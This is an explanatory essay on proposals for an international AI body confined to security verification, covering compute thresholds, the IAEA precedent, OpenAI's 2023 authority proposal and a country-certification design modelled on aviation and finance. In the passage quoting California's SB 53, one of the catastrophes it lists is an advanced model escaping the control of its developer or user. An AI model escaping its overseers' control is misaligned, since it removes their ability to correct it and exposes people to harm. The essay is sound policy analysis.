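# Proposals to limit an international AI body to security verification

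## International checks, national regulation and the nuclear model

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through their own laws on products, privacy, discrimination and speech. Since 2023, several researchers and companies have proposed adding an international body, and some of them would confine it to security verification, which means checking compliance with agreed limits on AI that could cause catastrophe across borders. National authorities would still handle ordinary safety regulation, which covers faulty products, biased decisions, privacy breaches and unlawful content.

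Two hypothetical companies in the same country illustrate how a narrow mandate would divide oversight. Northern Compute plans to train a model on tens of thousands of specialised chips for several months, and nobody can say in advance whether the model will help users break into power grids or design a pathogen. Fairhire sells a tool that ranks job applicants and marks women down. An international inspector would visit Northern Compute's data centre, check the size of the training run against whatever limit states had agreed, and perhaps ask for the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help cause mass harm. Fairhire would be outside the inspector's remit, and a rejected applicant would complain to a national regulator or sue in a national court. This would be true even if Fairhire's tool ran on Northern Compute's model, which is fairly likely because many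 products can share one general-purpose model.

A treaty can keep such a body small in several ways. It can restrict the body to investigating catastrophic risk, give it authority only over systems above some level of computation or capability, or have it audit states and never deal with firms.

These limits can give different results. A body confined only by subject could question a small laboratory about a modest but dangerous biology model. A body confined only by threshold could not investigate that laboratory, but it could in principle ask whether a very large model discriminates against women. A body confined only by level would check whether the country's own regulator does its job, without visiting any companies itself. It might grant or withhold approval of the whole national system (jurisdictional certification, an idea that draws on aviation, shipping and finance). A treaty can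 combine the limits, and many of the disagreements in this field are about which ones to rely on.

Limiting an international AI body by subject requires a definition of catastrophe, and California law already contains one. The definition in Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers foreseeable and material risks that an advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore excludes harm from a biased hiring tool, regardless of how many people are affected.

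### Training compute and frontier models

Most proposals that set a limit by threshold measure computation. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's numerical parameters to fit a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Most of them use numbers in floating-point format, so the usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 10,000 such chips about a year, and longer in practice, because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

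FLOP measures the total number of floating-point operations in a computation, while FLOP per second, often written FLOPS, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes the two because a rule can apply to either. A limit on FLOP applies to a training run, while a limit on FLOPS applies to the hardware in a building, however its owner uses it. Some papers confuse the two. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, describes compute thresholds as measured in operations per second but lists values between 10^24 and 10^26 that only make sense as totals.

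A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule or an authority's powers apply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later rescinded, required companies to report models above 10^26 operations. California uses the same figure to define a "frontier model", a term that more loosely means a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

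The two meanings diverge as AI advances. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times California's threshold and fifty times Europe's. Many developers do not publish their totals, so there may have been larger runs. California's legislators anticipated this divergence and told a state department to review the definition every year from 2027.

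Opinions also differ on what to include in the total. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. Heim and Koessler would count only the original run because, they argue, later adjustments usually add little computation and many developers repeat them on the same model. They concede that these adjustments can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

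Nobody in this debate thinks that the number of operations used to train a model directly measures its danger. Heim and Koessler treat the number as an "initial filter" and argue that it should not alone decide which precautions a developer must take. A regulator can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the developer's secrets. Models above the threshold then undergo closer examination, for instance through capability evaluations, which test what a model can do.

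Computing power appeals to an international inspector because it depends on physical objects, whereas data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost and a published method cannot be recalled. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that set chips apart. Large clusters are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw a great deal of power. Chips are excludable because whoever holds them can prevent others from using them. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. The fourth property is that very few companies can make them. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. The machines that print the finest patterns came only from the Dutch firm ASML, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market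 for data-centre graphics processors. Those shares are several years old, but ownership of the finished chips has since become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, five American companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024.

Some of this counting already happens without a treaty. Epoch AI tracks data centres through satellite images and building permits, and in September 2026 it added estimates of the computing capacity each of five leading developers uses (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). These outside estimates fall far short of verification. Sastry and colleagues point out that a state could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding a data centre does not tell an inspector what is running in it. Monitoring the computations would show this, but they judge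 such monitoring "likely unacceptably intrusive" between states with present techniques.

### The nuclear model

Sastry and colleagues also compare AI chips with uranium enrichment because both need heavy investment, pass through a few bottlenecks, and yield something with peaceful and harmful uses. The comparison predates their paper, and OpenAI had invoked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in May 2023. The IAEA is a precedent for a narrow mandate in particular because states have split nuclear oversight between the agency and themselves.

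The IAEA works against the spread of nuclear weapons through safeguards, technical measures by which it independently verifies a state's legal commitment not to divert nuclear material to explosive devices (IAEA, 2015). The agency's founding Statute, which opened for signature in October 1956, did not impose safeguards on any state's domestic industry. They applied only to projects that the agency assisted and where states asked for them. The later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires its members without nuclear weapons to conclude safeguards agreements with the agency. The treaty also limits the subject of these safeguards by law, since states accept them "for the exclusive purpose of verification" of their obligations under the treaty, as quoted in *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (Hiroshima for Peace).

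A state first declares the type and quantity of its nuclear material, and the IAEA then verifies that the declaration is correct and complete, according to the Arms Control Association. Inspectors audit a plant's records against the state's reports, measure the inventory and take environmental samples. Between visits, the agency monitors the plant with tamper-proof seals and cameras. Under the standard agreements, routine inspections cover only "strategic points", the IAEA's term for the places through which nuclear material should flow. Inspectors report any breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the agency's Board of Governors. The Board must report non-compliance to all members and to the United Nations Security Council.

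The IAEA's safeguards operation is fairly small for what it covers. By the agency's own figures, in 2015 the operation had 883 staff and contractors and a regular budget of 132.5 million euros, and it covered 1,286 facilities and other locations. In 2024 safeguards applied in 190 states (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*).

For reactor safety, by contrast, the Statute lets the IAEA write standards but apply them to a state's own activities only if the state asks. The main treaty is the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994 after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chornobyl. Article 4, reprinted in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), has each party carry out its obligations "within the framework of its national law". A national regulatory body, not the IAEA, licenses the siting, building and running of a plant. The parties write national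 reports, send one another written questions, and discuss the answers at review meetings, normally every three years. In *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, the IAEA calls the treaty an "incentive" convention with "non-coercive" peer review. The IAEA, which is the convention's secretariat, credits the process with improving safety, though its reasons are mostly about self-assessment and shared experience. As the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, notes, the convention has no verification provisions.

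Foreign inspectors may count a country's plutonium, but they do not license its reactors. Nuclear law divides responsibility by purpose, treating diversion to weapons as an international matter and accidents as a national one, however large the accident. After the Chornobyl accident spread contamination across much of Europe, states kept reactor safety under national control and added peer review and separate conventions on early warning and mutual assistance. Many of the AI proposals instead divide responsibility by the size of the harm, so a catastrophic AI accident would be an international matter. The nuclear precedent supports that part of the proposals less than it first appears to.

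Nuclear inspectors have a workable line to enforce because it is defined by physical materials. The IAEA Statute names plutonium-239, uranium-233, and uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233. The agency also uses a unit called the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. Missing material leaves a gap in the accounts. Compute offers part of this, since chips can be counted, but Sastry and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison. Chips give off no radiation that border detectors could pick up, and a capable model has a far wider range of uses than enriched uranium. A finished model is also a file, which has no nuclear counterpart. Once its weights (the numbers set by training) are public, a person with moderate skill can run the model without owning the computers that trained it.

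The IAEA has never confined itself to safeguards either. The Union of International Associations' *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* lists a department for nuclear safety and security alongside the one for safeguards. In projects the agency assists, Article XII of its Statute lets inspectors check health and safety measures during the same visit in which they account for nuclear material. The agency is better described as one organisation with strong powers over diversion and mostly advisory powers over safety. A designer of an AI body could copy that arrangement without banning the body from safety work altogether.

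### The case for a narrow mandate, and the worry about it

The first general argument for limiting the body to security verification is that governments may be more willing to accept it. A government that would never let foreigners review its rules on speech or hiring might let them count chips, and a short list of duties gives negotiators less to disagree about. The nuclear record loosely fits this argument. Binding safeguards apply in about 190 states, while the much less demanding nuclear safety convention had 98 parties in December 2025. But safeguards came as part of a larger treaty, and a country with no reactors has less reason to join a convention about reactor safety, so the comparison is weak evidence.

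A narrow mandate also limits intrusion, because inspectors who check only one thing need to see fewer commercial and military secrets. This advantage can shrink if checking that one thing comes to require more access. Many states have accepted an Additional Protocol to their nuclear safeguards agreements, which gives inspectors access to uranium mines, to information on fuel-cycle research and to any building on a nuclear site, in some cases at two hours' notice. Nuclear Engineering International counted 136 states with such a protocol in force in 2023. Inspectors were given this wider access to check the same subject, because checking declared material alone could not rule out a hidden programme. An AI inspectorate would face the same pressure to widen its access as soon as anyone suspected a hidden data centre.

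Countries also disagree, often for good reasons, about privacy, offensive speech and what counts as unfair treatment, and a single world standard would have to override some of their views. They disagree much less about whether a model should help a stranger make a biological weapon.

The general worry is that the boundary will not hold. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less computation, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below a threshold it would once have exceeded. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues on these grounds that FLOP ceilings may fail to track the models that matter. California's legislators conceded something similar in their own law, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

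A state legislature can update a law by passing another bill, but amending the IAEA's Statute takes a two-thirds vote of its General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. The Statute does let the Board of Governors add new fissionable materials to the controlled list on its own, without an amendment. An AI treaty that set a numerical threshold would need a similar provision, and states would have to decide how far they trust a board to change the threshold.

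## OpenAI's proposal of May 2023

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI proposed an international authority for the most powerful AI, modelled on the IAEA. The proposal takes up one paragraph of *Governance of superintelligence*, a blog post of under a thousand words by three of the company's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They limit the authority's mandate to certain subjects and to AI above a threshold, and they leave most of the details open.

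Altman, the chief executive, had given US senators an earlier version of the idea six days before, at a hearing on 16 May (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He proposed three measures for the United States: a new agency that would license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licences, tests for dangerous capabilities that a model would have to pass before release, and audits by outside experts. When Senator Dick Durbin asked how an international authority could work, Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent, while admitting that the idea sounded naive. He thought it workable because competitive chips were scarce and the United States had power over the companies involved. Later he told Senator Lindsey Graham that the controls needed global effect but did not necessarily need a world organisation.

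In the post, Altman and his co-founders settled on an international authority, though only as something the world would "likely" need "eventually".

### The authority's powers

The founders were writing about superintelligence, meaning future systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They proposed coordination among the leading developers, an international authority, and research into making superintelligence safe.

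Any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would come under the authority. The authority could inspect the project's systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and limit deployment. It could also impose security requirements, presumably to prevent theft of model weights. The founders end this list with "etc.", so anyone drafting a treaty from it would have to decide what other powers the authority would have.

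The founders think their proposal may be practicable mainly because someone could track compute and energy use. They claim only that tracking "could go a long way" and gives "some hope". Tracking energy as well as compute is sensible, since a power company's records might reveal a data centre that its owner had not declared.

The authority could use tracking to identify which projects to examine, but most of the listed powers require much more. A count of Northern Compute's chips cannot show whether its model meets a safety standard. Someone has to write the standard, test the model and decide what counts as a pass. Restricting deployment goes further, because the authority would decide whether a company may sell its product to everyone, to a few vetted customers or to nobody. That is close to licensing, which states have kept for themselves in the nuclear case. OpenAI's authority would therefore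 oversee few projects but have more power over each one than the IAEA has over a power station.

The post's passage on coordination would give the authority another job. The founders suggest that major governments could set up a joint project for existing efforts to merge into, or that everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, with the authority's "backing power" behind the limit. To enforce it, the authority would have to measure every leading developer's models on a common scale and compare them with the previous year's. This is a much larger task than checking whether a single project has crossed a threshold.

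The founders also sketch a route to the authority. Companies would first voluntarily adopt some of the requirements it might one day impose. Individual countries would then implement them, and the international authority would come last. The founders give no dates or conditions for moving between stages.

In the first stage, companies would have to guess at the rules because nobody has written them yet, and governments might well start from those guesses. Quartz described this step as companies drawing up a list of potential requirements, which goes slightly beyond the founders' wording but is probably what would happen. In July 2023 OpenAI, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic announced the Frontier Model Forum. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, called it a trade organisation that would try to craft new regulations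 and policies. The forum illustrates how hard it can be to separate voluntary standard-setting from lobbying, though it was not a prototype of the authority.

The second stage had some support in Washington. The law firm Pillsbury named Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators at the May hearing who favoured a federal AI agency. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, was more guarded, warning that companies would "run circles around" an agency without money and scientific expertise. He listed the IAEA itself among the bodies with more failures than successes.

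### The two limits on its mandate

The founders want the authority to "focus on reducing existential risk" and to leave other issues to individual countries. Their only example of such an issue is deciding what an AI may say. They do not define existential risk, which usually means the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

The founders set out the threshold limit under the heading "What's not in scope". Companies and open-source projects (which publish their models for others to use and modify) could develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without this kind of regulation. The founders give licences and audits as examples of the burdens these developers would avoid.

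This second limit goes further than a limit on an international body needs to. A narrow mandate would normally leave national regulators free to license or audit smaller models, but the founders object to this kind of regulation whoever imposes it, so they seem to be advising national governments against it too. Altman had been more supportive of audits at the hearing. During a discussion of the models of the time, Blumenthal suggested independent labs that would publish scorecards for AI models, and Altman called independent audits "very important", though he may have had a lighter kind of audit in mind.

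The two limits match only if every existential risk comes from a model above the threshold. A small laboratory with a dangerous biology model, for example, would escape the authority's licences and audits. Altman told Welch that a developer could "still cause great harm with a smaller model" and that small developers should have to comply with some rules, but the post contains none.

The proposal also leaves a gap above the threshold. If criminals used Northern Compute's model to shut down hospitals across three countries, thousands of people might die, but humanity would not be in danger of extinction. California's later definition of catastrophic risk could cover such an attack. A strict reading of the founders' text would leave it to the three countries, although it crosses their borders and they might want international help more than in almost any other case. A looser reading is possible,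 because an agency told to "focus" on one subject may still take up others. The nuclear treaty's "exclusive purpose" wording leaves less room for this.

The founders' one example of a national issue, what an AI may say, is not entirely clear, because it could include instructions for making a pathogen. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes the record of a March 2023 meeting at which OpenAI told European officials that it could adjust its models' instructions so that they refused to explain how to make dangerous substances. A developer can use the same method to stop a model from producing insults or pornography. An international authority that tested whether models refused dangerous requests would be judging what an AI may say, at least on a few subjects, and the founders do not explain where its judgement should stop.

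The founders' remarks on public input complicate the matter again. They argue that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems", within which individual users would have a lot of control. These bounds would surely include limits on speech, so it is unclear whether each country would set them or some global vote would. The founders say they do not yet know how to design the mechanism.

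### The missing threshold

The founders give no number for the threshold, do not say who would set it, and do not choose between capability and compute as the measure. Altman had discussed that choice with Senator Jon Ossoff at the hearing. He thought a compute threshold would be the easiest to write but would have to go up or down as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred to define the regime by what a model can do, which he considered harder but more accurate, and he would have left the list of capabilities to Congress.

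The choice between a compute threshold and a capability threshold determines when the authority can act. Under a compute threshold, an inspector could arrive before training starts. A capability threshold depends on what the finished model can do, so the authority would have to rely on forecasts or test models that might turn out to be below the threshold and outside its powers.

Ossoff pressed Altman for examples of capabilities, and Altman gave two, stressing that he was speaking off the cuff. The first was helping to create novel biological agents, the sort of danger people usually have in mind for an international body. The second was persuading or manipulating people and changing their beliefs. A model that does this well could cause a disaster, but it could also be used to sell insurance or win a local election. An authority that adopted the second example would soon be studying political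 speech, which Altman's own post six days later left to individual countries.

The post also does not address enforcement. "Any effort" would literally include a government's military laboratory, but the founders do not discuss whether states would admit inspectors to one. The IAEA has a procedure for a breach, but the founders do not explain what would happen to a developer that refused an audit. They also do not explain which states would belong to the authority or how it would acquire legal power over a private company.

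The founders argue that halting superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Their own authority would also need considerable surveillance, since it could not govern every large project without finding the ones that developers had hidden. Its job would be easier than enforcing a complete halt, because it could ignore projects below the threshold. But the founders also observe that building a superintelligence gets cheaper each year. If so, a threshold low enough to cover every dangerous project would cover more projects over time, and some would be easier to hide.

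### The charge of self-interest

Some of the press found it odd that a company would ask for its own regulator. Fortune (2023) described Altman and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as technology leaders asking governments to step in. A week after the post, Altman and other AI executives signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Gizmodo (2023) allowed that executives making such appeals might really care about society, but argued that light-touch rules would be good for business and give companies an excuse when critics complained.

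This suspicion has at least two versions, and the threshold affects them differently. Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience who testified alongside Altman, warned the senators of regulatory capture, in which rules do little except burden small competitors until only large companies can comply. OpenAI's threshold is a fairly good answer to that as long as it stays high, because it exempts small companies and open-source projects. Altman told Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

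The other version is that an agency for distant risks suited a company facing regulation of its present products. The threshold strengthens this suspicion because, by the company's own account, the authority would have had no power over anything OpenAI was selling when it made the proposal. The founders judged the risks of existing systems to be in line with those of "other Internet technologies", and Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that his licensing scheme was not meant for what models could do at the time.

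A month later, Perrigo published documents that gave this charge some support. The European Union was drafting its AI Act, which would put strict duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight on systems it classed as high-risk. In a seven-page paper sent to European officials in September 2022, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although people might put it to high-risk uses. The company also asked that some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions, not count as high-risk. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 no longer suggested that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk, and it gave the makers of large models a shorter list of duties.

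Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for." Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, said OpenAI was in effect asking to be trusted to regulate itself. He found it confusing that the company asked politicians for regulation and boasted of its safety measures, but objected when anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested the paper, that the Act had changed a great deal since, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

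The founders had already addressed this point in their post, before these documents came out. "We must mitigate the risks of today's AI technology too," they write, but they consider society's likely approaches appropriate for those risks. They fear that applying similar standards to technology far below the threshold would weaken the focus on the systems that worry them most. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement, gave Gizmodo a similar reason for keeping that statement short, saying that a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message".

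This is a reasonable argument for giving one international agency one job. An inspectorate that handled both hiring software and superintelligence might well spend most of its time on hiring software, because that is where the complaints would be. The argument is much less reassuring about present harms, because it relies on somebody else to regulate them. The United States had no national privacy law in 2023, and several senators had just described at a hearing their failure to regulate social media, one of the Internet technologies with which the founders compared AI. Montgomery, the IBM executive at the same hearing, said one danger of a new agency was that companies would escape responsibility for the harm they were already doing. Europe had a law on the way, but in the month of the post Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply.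 He soon withdrew the remark.

None of this proves that the founders proposed the authority as a distraction. OpenAI wrote its European paper eight months before the post, and Chander and Leufer were commenting on that paper. A company that sincerely thought its current products fairly harmless and its future ones dangerous would have lobbied in much the same way. Altman's tone later changed, and in May 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he asked senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". That doesn't settle the question either, because the politics had also changed by then.

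Whatever the founders' motives, OpenAI had a commercial interest in a high threshold, because its products would stay below it for longer. That is a good reason for someone other than the leading developers to set the threshold, but the process the post proposes for creating an authority begins with those developers.

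## Certifying countries instead of companies, summer 2023

The authority OpenAI proposed would have inspected developers itself. Within three months of the company's post, two overlapping groups of researchers had described a less intrusive arrangement, in which an international body checks whether each country regulates its own developers properly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) treated this as one option among several. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023) developed it into a detailed design. Ho's group included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Trager's included two people from Microsoft.

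### Two jobs for a governance organisation

Ho and colleagues describe four kinds of institution. One would assess the science, another would widen access to advanced AI, and a third would carry out safety research. Only the fourth, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set rules, and it would have two objectives.

One objective is to harmonise national regulation. The organisation would write safety standards, so that each regulator doesn't have to develop them alone, and help countries put them into practice. Companies would then face fewer conflicting rules. The other objective is to monitor compliance, which Ho and colleagues think may be necessary where states have reasons to undercut one another. For example, a government might be lenient with its own developers to help them get ahead.

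Monitoring can be more or less intrusive. States might report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering go further and check whether each country has adopted the right rules, and sometimes whether it enforces them. Inspections of large data centres would be more intrusive still, resembling nuclear safeguards. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

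Of the two objectives, only monitoring comes close to security verification. Harmonisation tends to widen a mandate, because a company that sells in many countries would like common rules on privacy as much as on pathogens.

Ho and colleagues want the organisation to focus on advanced systems that pose significant global risks. But they warn that it will be hard to decide which AI tools should stay freely available and which should come under national or international control. They argue that AI differs from nuclear materials and aviation because billions of people already use it every day. The frontier also moves quickly, and models that had been at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. They cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a project that costs $100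 million today, which few companies can afford, would cost about $1 million in four years. An organisation that kept its original threshold would eventually have to supervise a great many firms. If it raised the threshold to follow the frontier, it would repeatedly lift controls on models it had recently considered dangerous. Ho and colleagues offer no rule for choosing between these two approaches.

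### The International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues propose that states create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify national jurisdictions, "not firms or AI projects". To earn a certificate, a country would have to write the international minimum standards into its own law and show that it can reliably enforce them. The IAIO would probably judge results as well as laws, on the model of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and assesses how well countries achieve 11 outcomes.

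As an example of a standard, Trager and colleagues describe a system of three licences that every certified country might have to run.

| What needs a licence | Example threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and deploying a frontier model | More than 10^24 FLOP | Advance information on training method, data and hardware; an evaluation of risks; security measures and controls on access to the finished model |
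| A firm that trains models | A certain amount of compute (no figure given) | Secure systems, compliance with guidance on sharing models, a record of following the rules |
| A data centre or its operator | More than 1,000 data-centre-quality chips | An account of all such chips bought, strong cybersecurity, reports on customers who train frontier models, no service to unlicensed firms or projects |

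Trager and colleagues expected the FLOP figure to need adjusting as algorithms improved, and Grok 4's training run has since used about 500 times that amount. National regulators would issue all three licences. They would also need the technical means to confirm that a project ran on the hardware its developer had named. The IAIO would help write the standards and then audit the regulators.

Certification would be enforced through trade. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips and other inputs for AI. Each member would impose these penalties under its own trade law, so the IAIO would not need a treaty giving it powers of its own. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests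 that a few major players could start it and use their trade policies to bring in everyone else.

A stronger version would make adopting the trade bans a condition of certification. International sanctions usually suffer from free riding, because each government would rather others bear the cost of punishing an offender. If every certified country has already written the ban into law, punishment becomes the default, and a government that wants to spare an offender must get the international rules changed. Trager and colleagues say a similar requirement has worked well in some areas of maritime regulation.

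Countries with few specialists could ask the IAIO to monitor their firms for them. The IAIO's staff would do the technical work, and the home government would impose any penalties. This would be cheaper than building an agency from nothing, and it might suit a country whose own cybersecurity is too weak to protect a developer's data. The IAIO would inspect some companies under this arrangement, but only at their government's request.

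### A limit by level, with the subject left open

OpenAI's founders proposed an authority that would deal only with existential risk but have strong powers over individual projects. The IAIO could set standards on any subject states agreed on, but it would have no role inside companies unless a government invited it in.

Certifying countries instead of companies does not by itself narrow the range of risks an international body covers. Trager and colleagues concentrate on frontier models and threats to public safety, because they think states' values and interests overlap most there, but they say the regime could also reduce other harms, including algorithmic bias. If governments agreed on a minimum standard for hiring software, for example, the IAIO would check whether the national regulator enforced it against Fairhire, the hypothetical seller of a biased hiring tool. The regulator would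 be doing ordinary safety regulation under international supervision. States could limit the IAIO to catastrophic risks, and Trager and colleagues recommend that they decide early which types of risk it should address.

Trager and colleagues exclude from the regime any AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They argue that private companies were doing most of the leading research and that civilian rules looked achievable, whereas arms control is slow and often fails. Civilian rules might also serve as a trial for military ones later.

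These are good reasons to start with civilian AI, but excluding military AI leaves a large gap in a body meant for security. The regime might cover a company's recruitment software but would exempt an army's model for attacking foreign power grids. A government could also exempt a project by moving it into the defence ministry.

### Why the inspectors would be national

Trager and colleagues leave inspection to national authorities mainly because they fear that international inspectors would spread the leading firms' secrets. Some tests require access to a model's internal parameters or to the environment in which the developer trained it. An inspector with that access could learn the firm's algorithms, data preparation methods and most important training settings. Hackers could also steal the inspectorate's records.

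Trager and colleagues think some spread of secrets "would be likely" if an international body examined the most advanced firms. They note a belief among historians of the IAEA that less advanced states used that agency to discover nuclear technology. Under their plan, the national regulator sees the firm's secrets and acts as a "firewall", because the IAIO examines only how the regulator works.

Some secrets could still get through the firewall, because the IAIO may need them to write good standards. If one company found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, the FLOP threshold ought to fall by about the same factor. But the IAIO would have to learn that the advance exists to know this, and that news alone could help the company's rivals.

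Trager and colleagues answer that many standards need no secret knowledge, such as a test of whether a model will explain how to carry out a terrorist attack. Regulators could also estimate how efficient algorithms have become without seeing them, by comparing the compute that models used with their test results. For more sensitive matters, the IAIO could copy the way the IAEA handles national intelligence. After the Gulf War revealed hidden nuclear sites in Iraq, the IAEA began to consider intelligence from its members. It let very few staff see the material and had them sign nondisclosure agreements, and states could brief the Director General in private. A government might even recommend an AI standard without explaining why, although other governments would then have less reason to adopt it. Trager and colleagues admit that such procedures probably won't solve the problem completely.

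The secrecy argument is strong against an international body that tests models, as OpenAI's would have, but weaker against one that only measures computation. An inspector who counts chips and reads a power meter learns much less about how a model works. Trager and colleagues seem to accept this, since they suggest that the IAIO itself could track the location and ownership of AI chips.

### How a country would lose its certificate

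Suppose that Northern Compute, the hypothetical developer, plans a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP in a data centre with 5,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The run would take a little over three weeks at the chips' rated speed, and perhaps twice that in practice. It would use three times the example threshold for models, and the data centre has five times the example number of chips. Both the model and the data centre therefore need licences, and Northern Compute very probably needs one as a firm.

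Northern Compute sends the regulator a description of its data, training method and hardware, and a risk evaluation of the model. The regulator is short of staff and approves everything within a day. Nobody reads the evaluation or checks which chips the company uses. The data centre reports the training run, as its licence requires, but the report goes unread.

Some months later, IAIO auditors visit the regulator. They have no right to enter the data centre, but they can ask how the regulator handled a sample of licences. They find the unread report and no sign of any check. They conclude that the country cannot reliably enforce its rules, and the IAIO withdraws the country's certificate.

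Other members then stop importing products that contain the country's AI, and perhaps stop selling it chips. Northern Compute loses its foreign customers, and so does Fairhire, which had nothing to do with the training run. A carmaker might too, if a local firm wrote its driver-assistance software. Such a broad penalty gives the government a reason to repair its regulator quickly, since half its industry will complain, but it is also very blunt. Trager and colleagues tie certification to "full compliance" and do not set out warnings, deadlines or partial bans, which a working agreement would surely need.

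The auditors in this story were also lucky that the data centre had sent in its report. Without that report, the regulator's files would have contained nothing suspicious, and the IAIO might have found the training run only through an independent record of the chips. By the time of the audit, Northern Compute had finished training its model and could have released it. Losing a certificate gives a country a strong reason to do better next time, which is adequate for many kinds of harm but less so for a catastrophe that a single model could cause.

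### What aviation's record suggests

Trager and colleagues take the IAIO's design from aviation, shipping and finance. Aviation offers the fullest evidence, because the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, has audited national aviation authorities since 1999. Its auditors use a standard list of questions (790 in the 2020 edition) about each country's laws, staff, licensing and inspections. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily, and ICAO publishes the scores online in its *Safety Audit Results*.

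The scores have risen slowly. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, the average for 159 states rose from 62.47 percent in 2014 to 68.67 percent in 2024. It reached 69 percent in 2025. When ICAO compared successive audits of the same country, the score had risen in 50 cases, by about 21 points on average, and fallen in 39, by about 15. ICAO takes this as a sign that its audits work, and they may well help, but scores fell in more than two in five of those cases.

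Individual countries can improve fast. *Nigeria Records Improved Aviation Safety Performance* (Izuora, 2026) reported that Nigeria's aviation safety score rose from 70.12 percent in 2023 to 91.45 percent after an ICAO mission in April 2026.

Countries are better at passing aviation laws than at acting on them. In 2024 the global average score was 78.3 percent for primary legislation, 63.1 percent for continuing surveillance of the industry and 57.1 percent for resolving known safety problems. On that last measure, ICAO's western and central African region averaged about 36 percent, while its European and North Atlantic region averaged about 70 percent. Northern Compute's regulator failed in the same way, because it had a good law but nobody to apply it. The aviation figures suggest that such failures would be common and that an AI body would have to audit enforcement as well as laws.

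ICAO also visits countries infrequently. In 2025 it carried out 20 audits and related activities, with seven postponements, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026). It identified 2,862 deficiencies that year and closed 985. At 20 a year, ICAO would need nearly a decade to reach every member once. Serkan Simitcioglu, who joined ICAO in 2026 to direct its monitoring work, said the agency should explore time limits on old audit results. An AI regulator that passed an audit in 2023, when its hardest task might have been licensing a 10^24 FLOP training run, would have had a very different job three years later.

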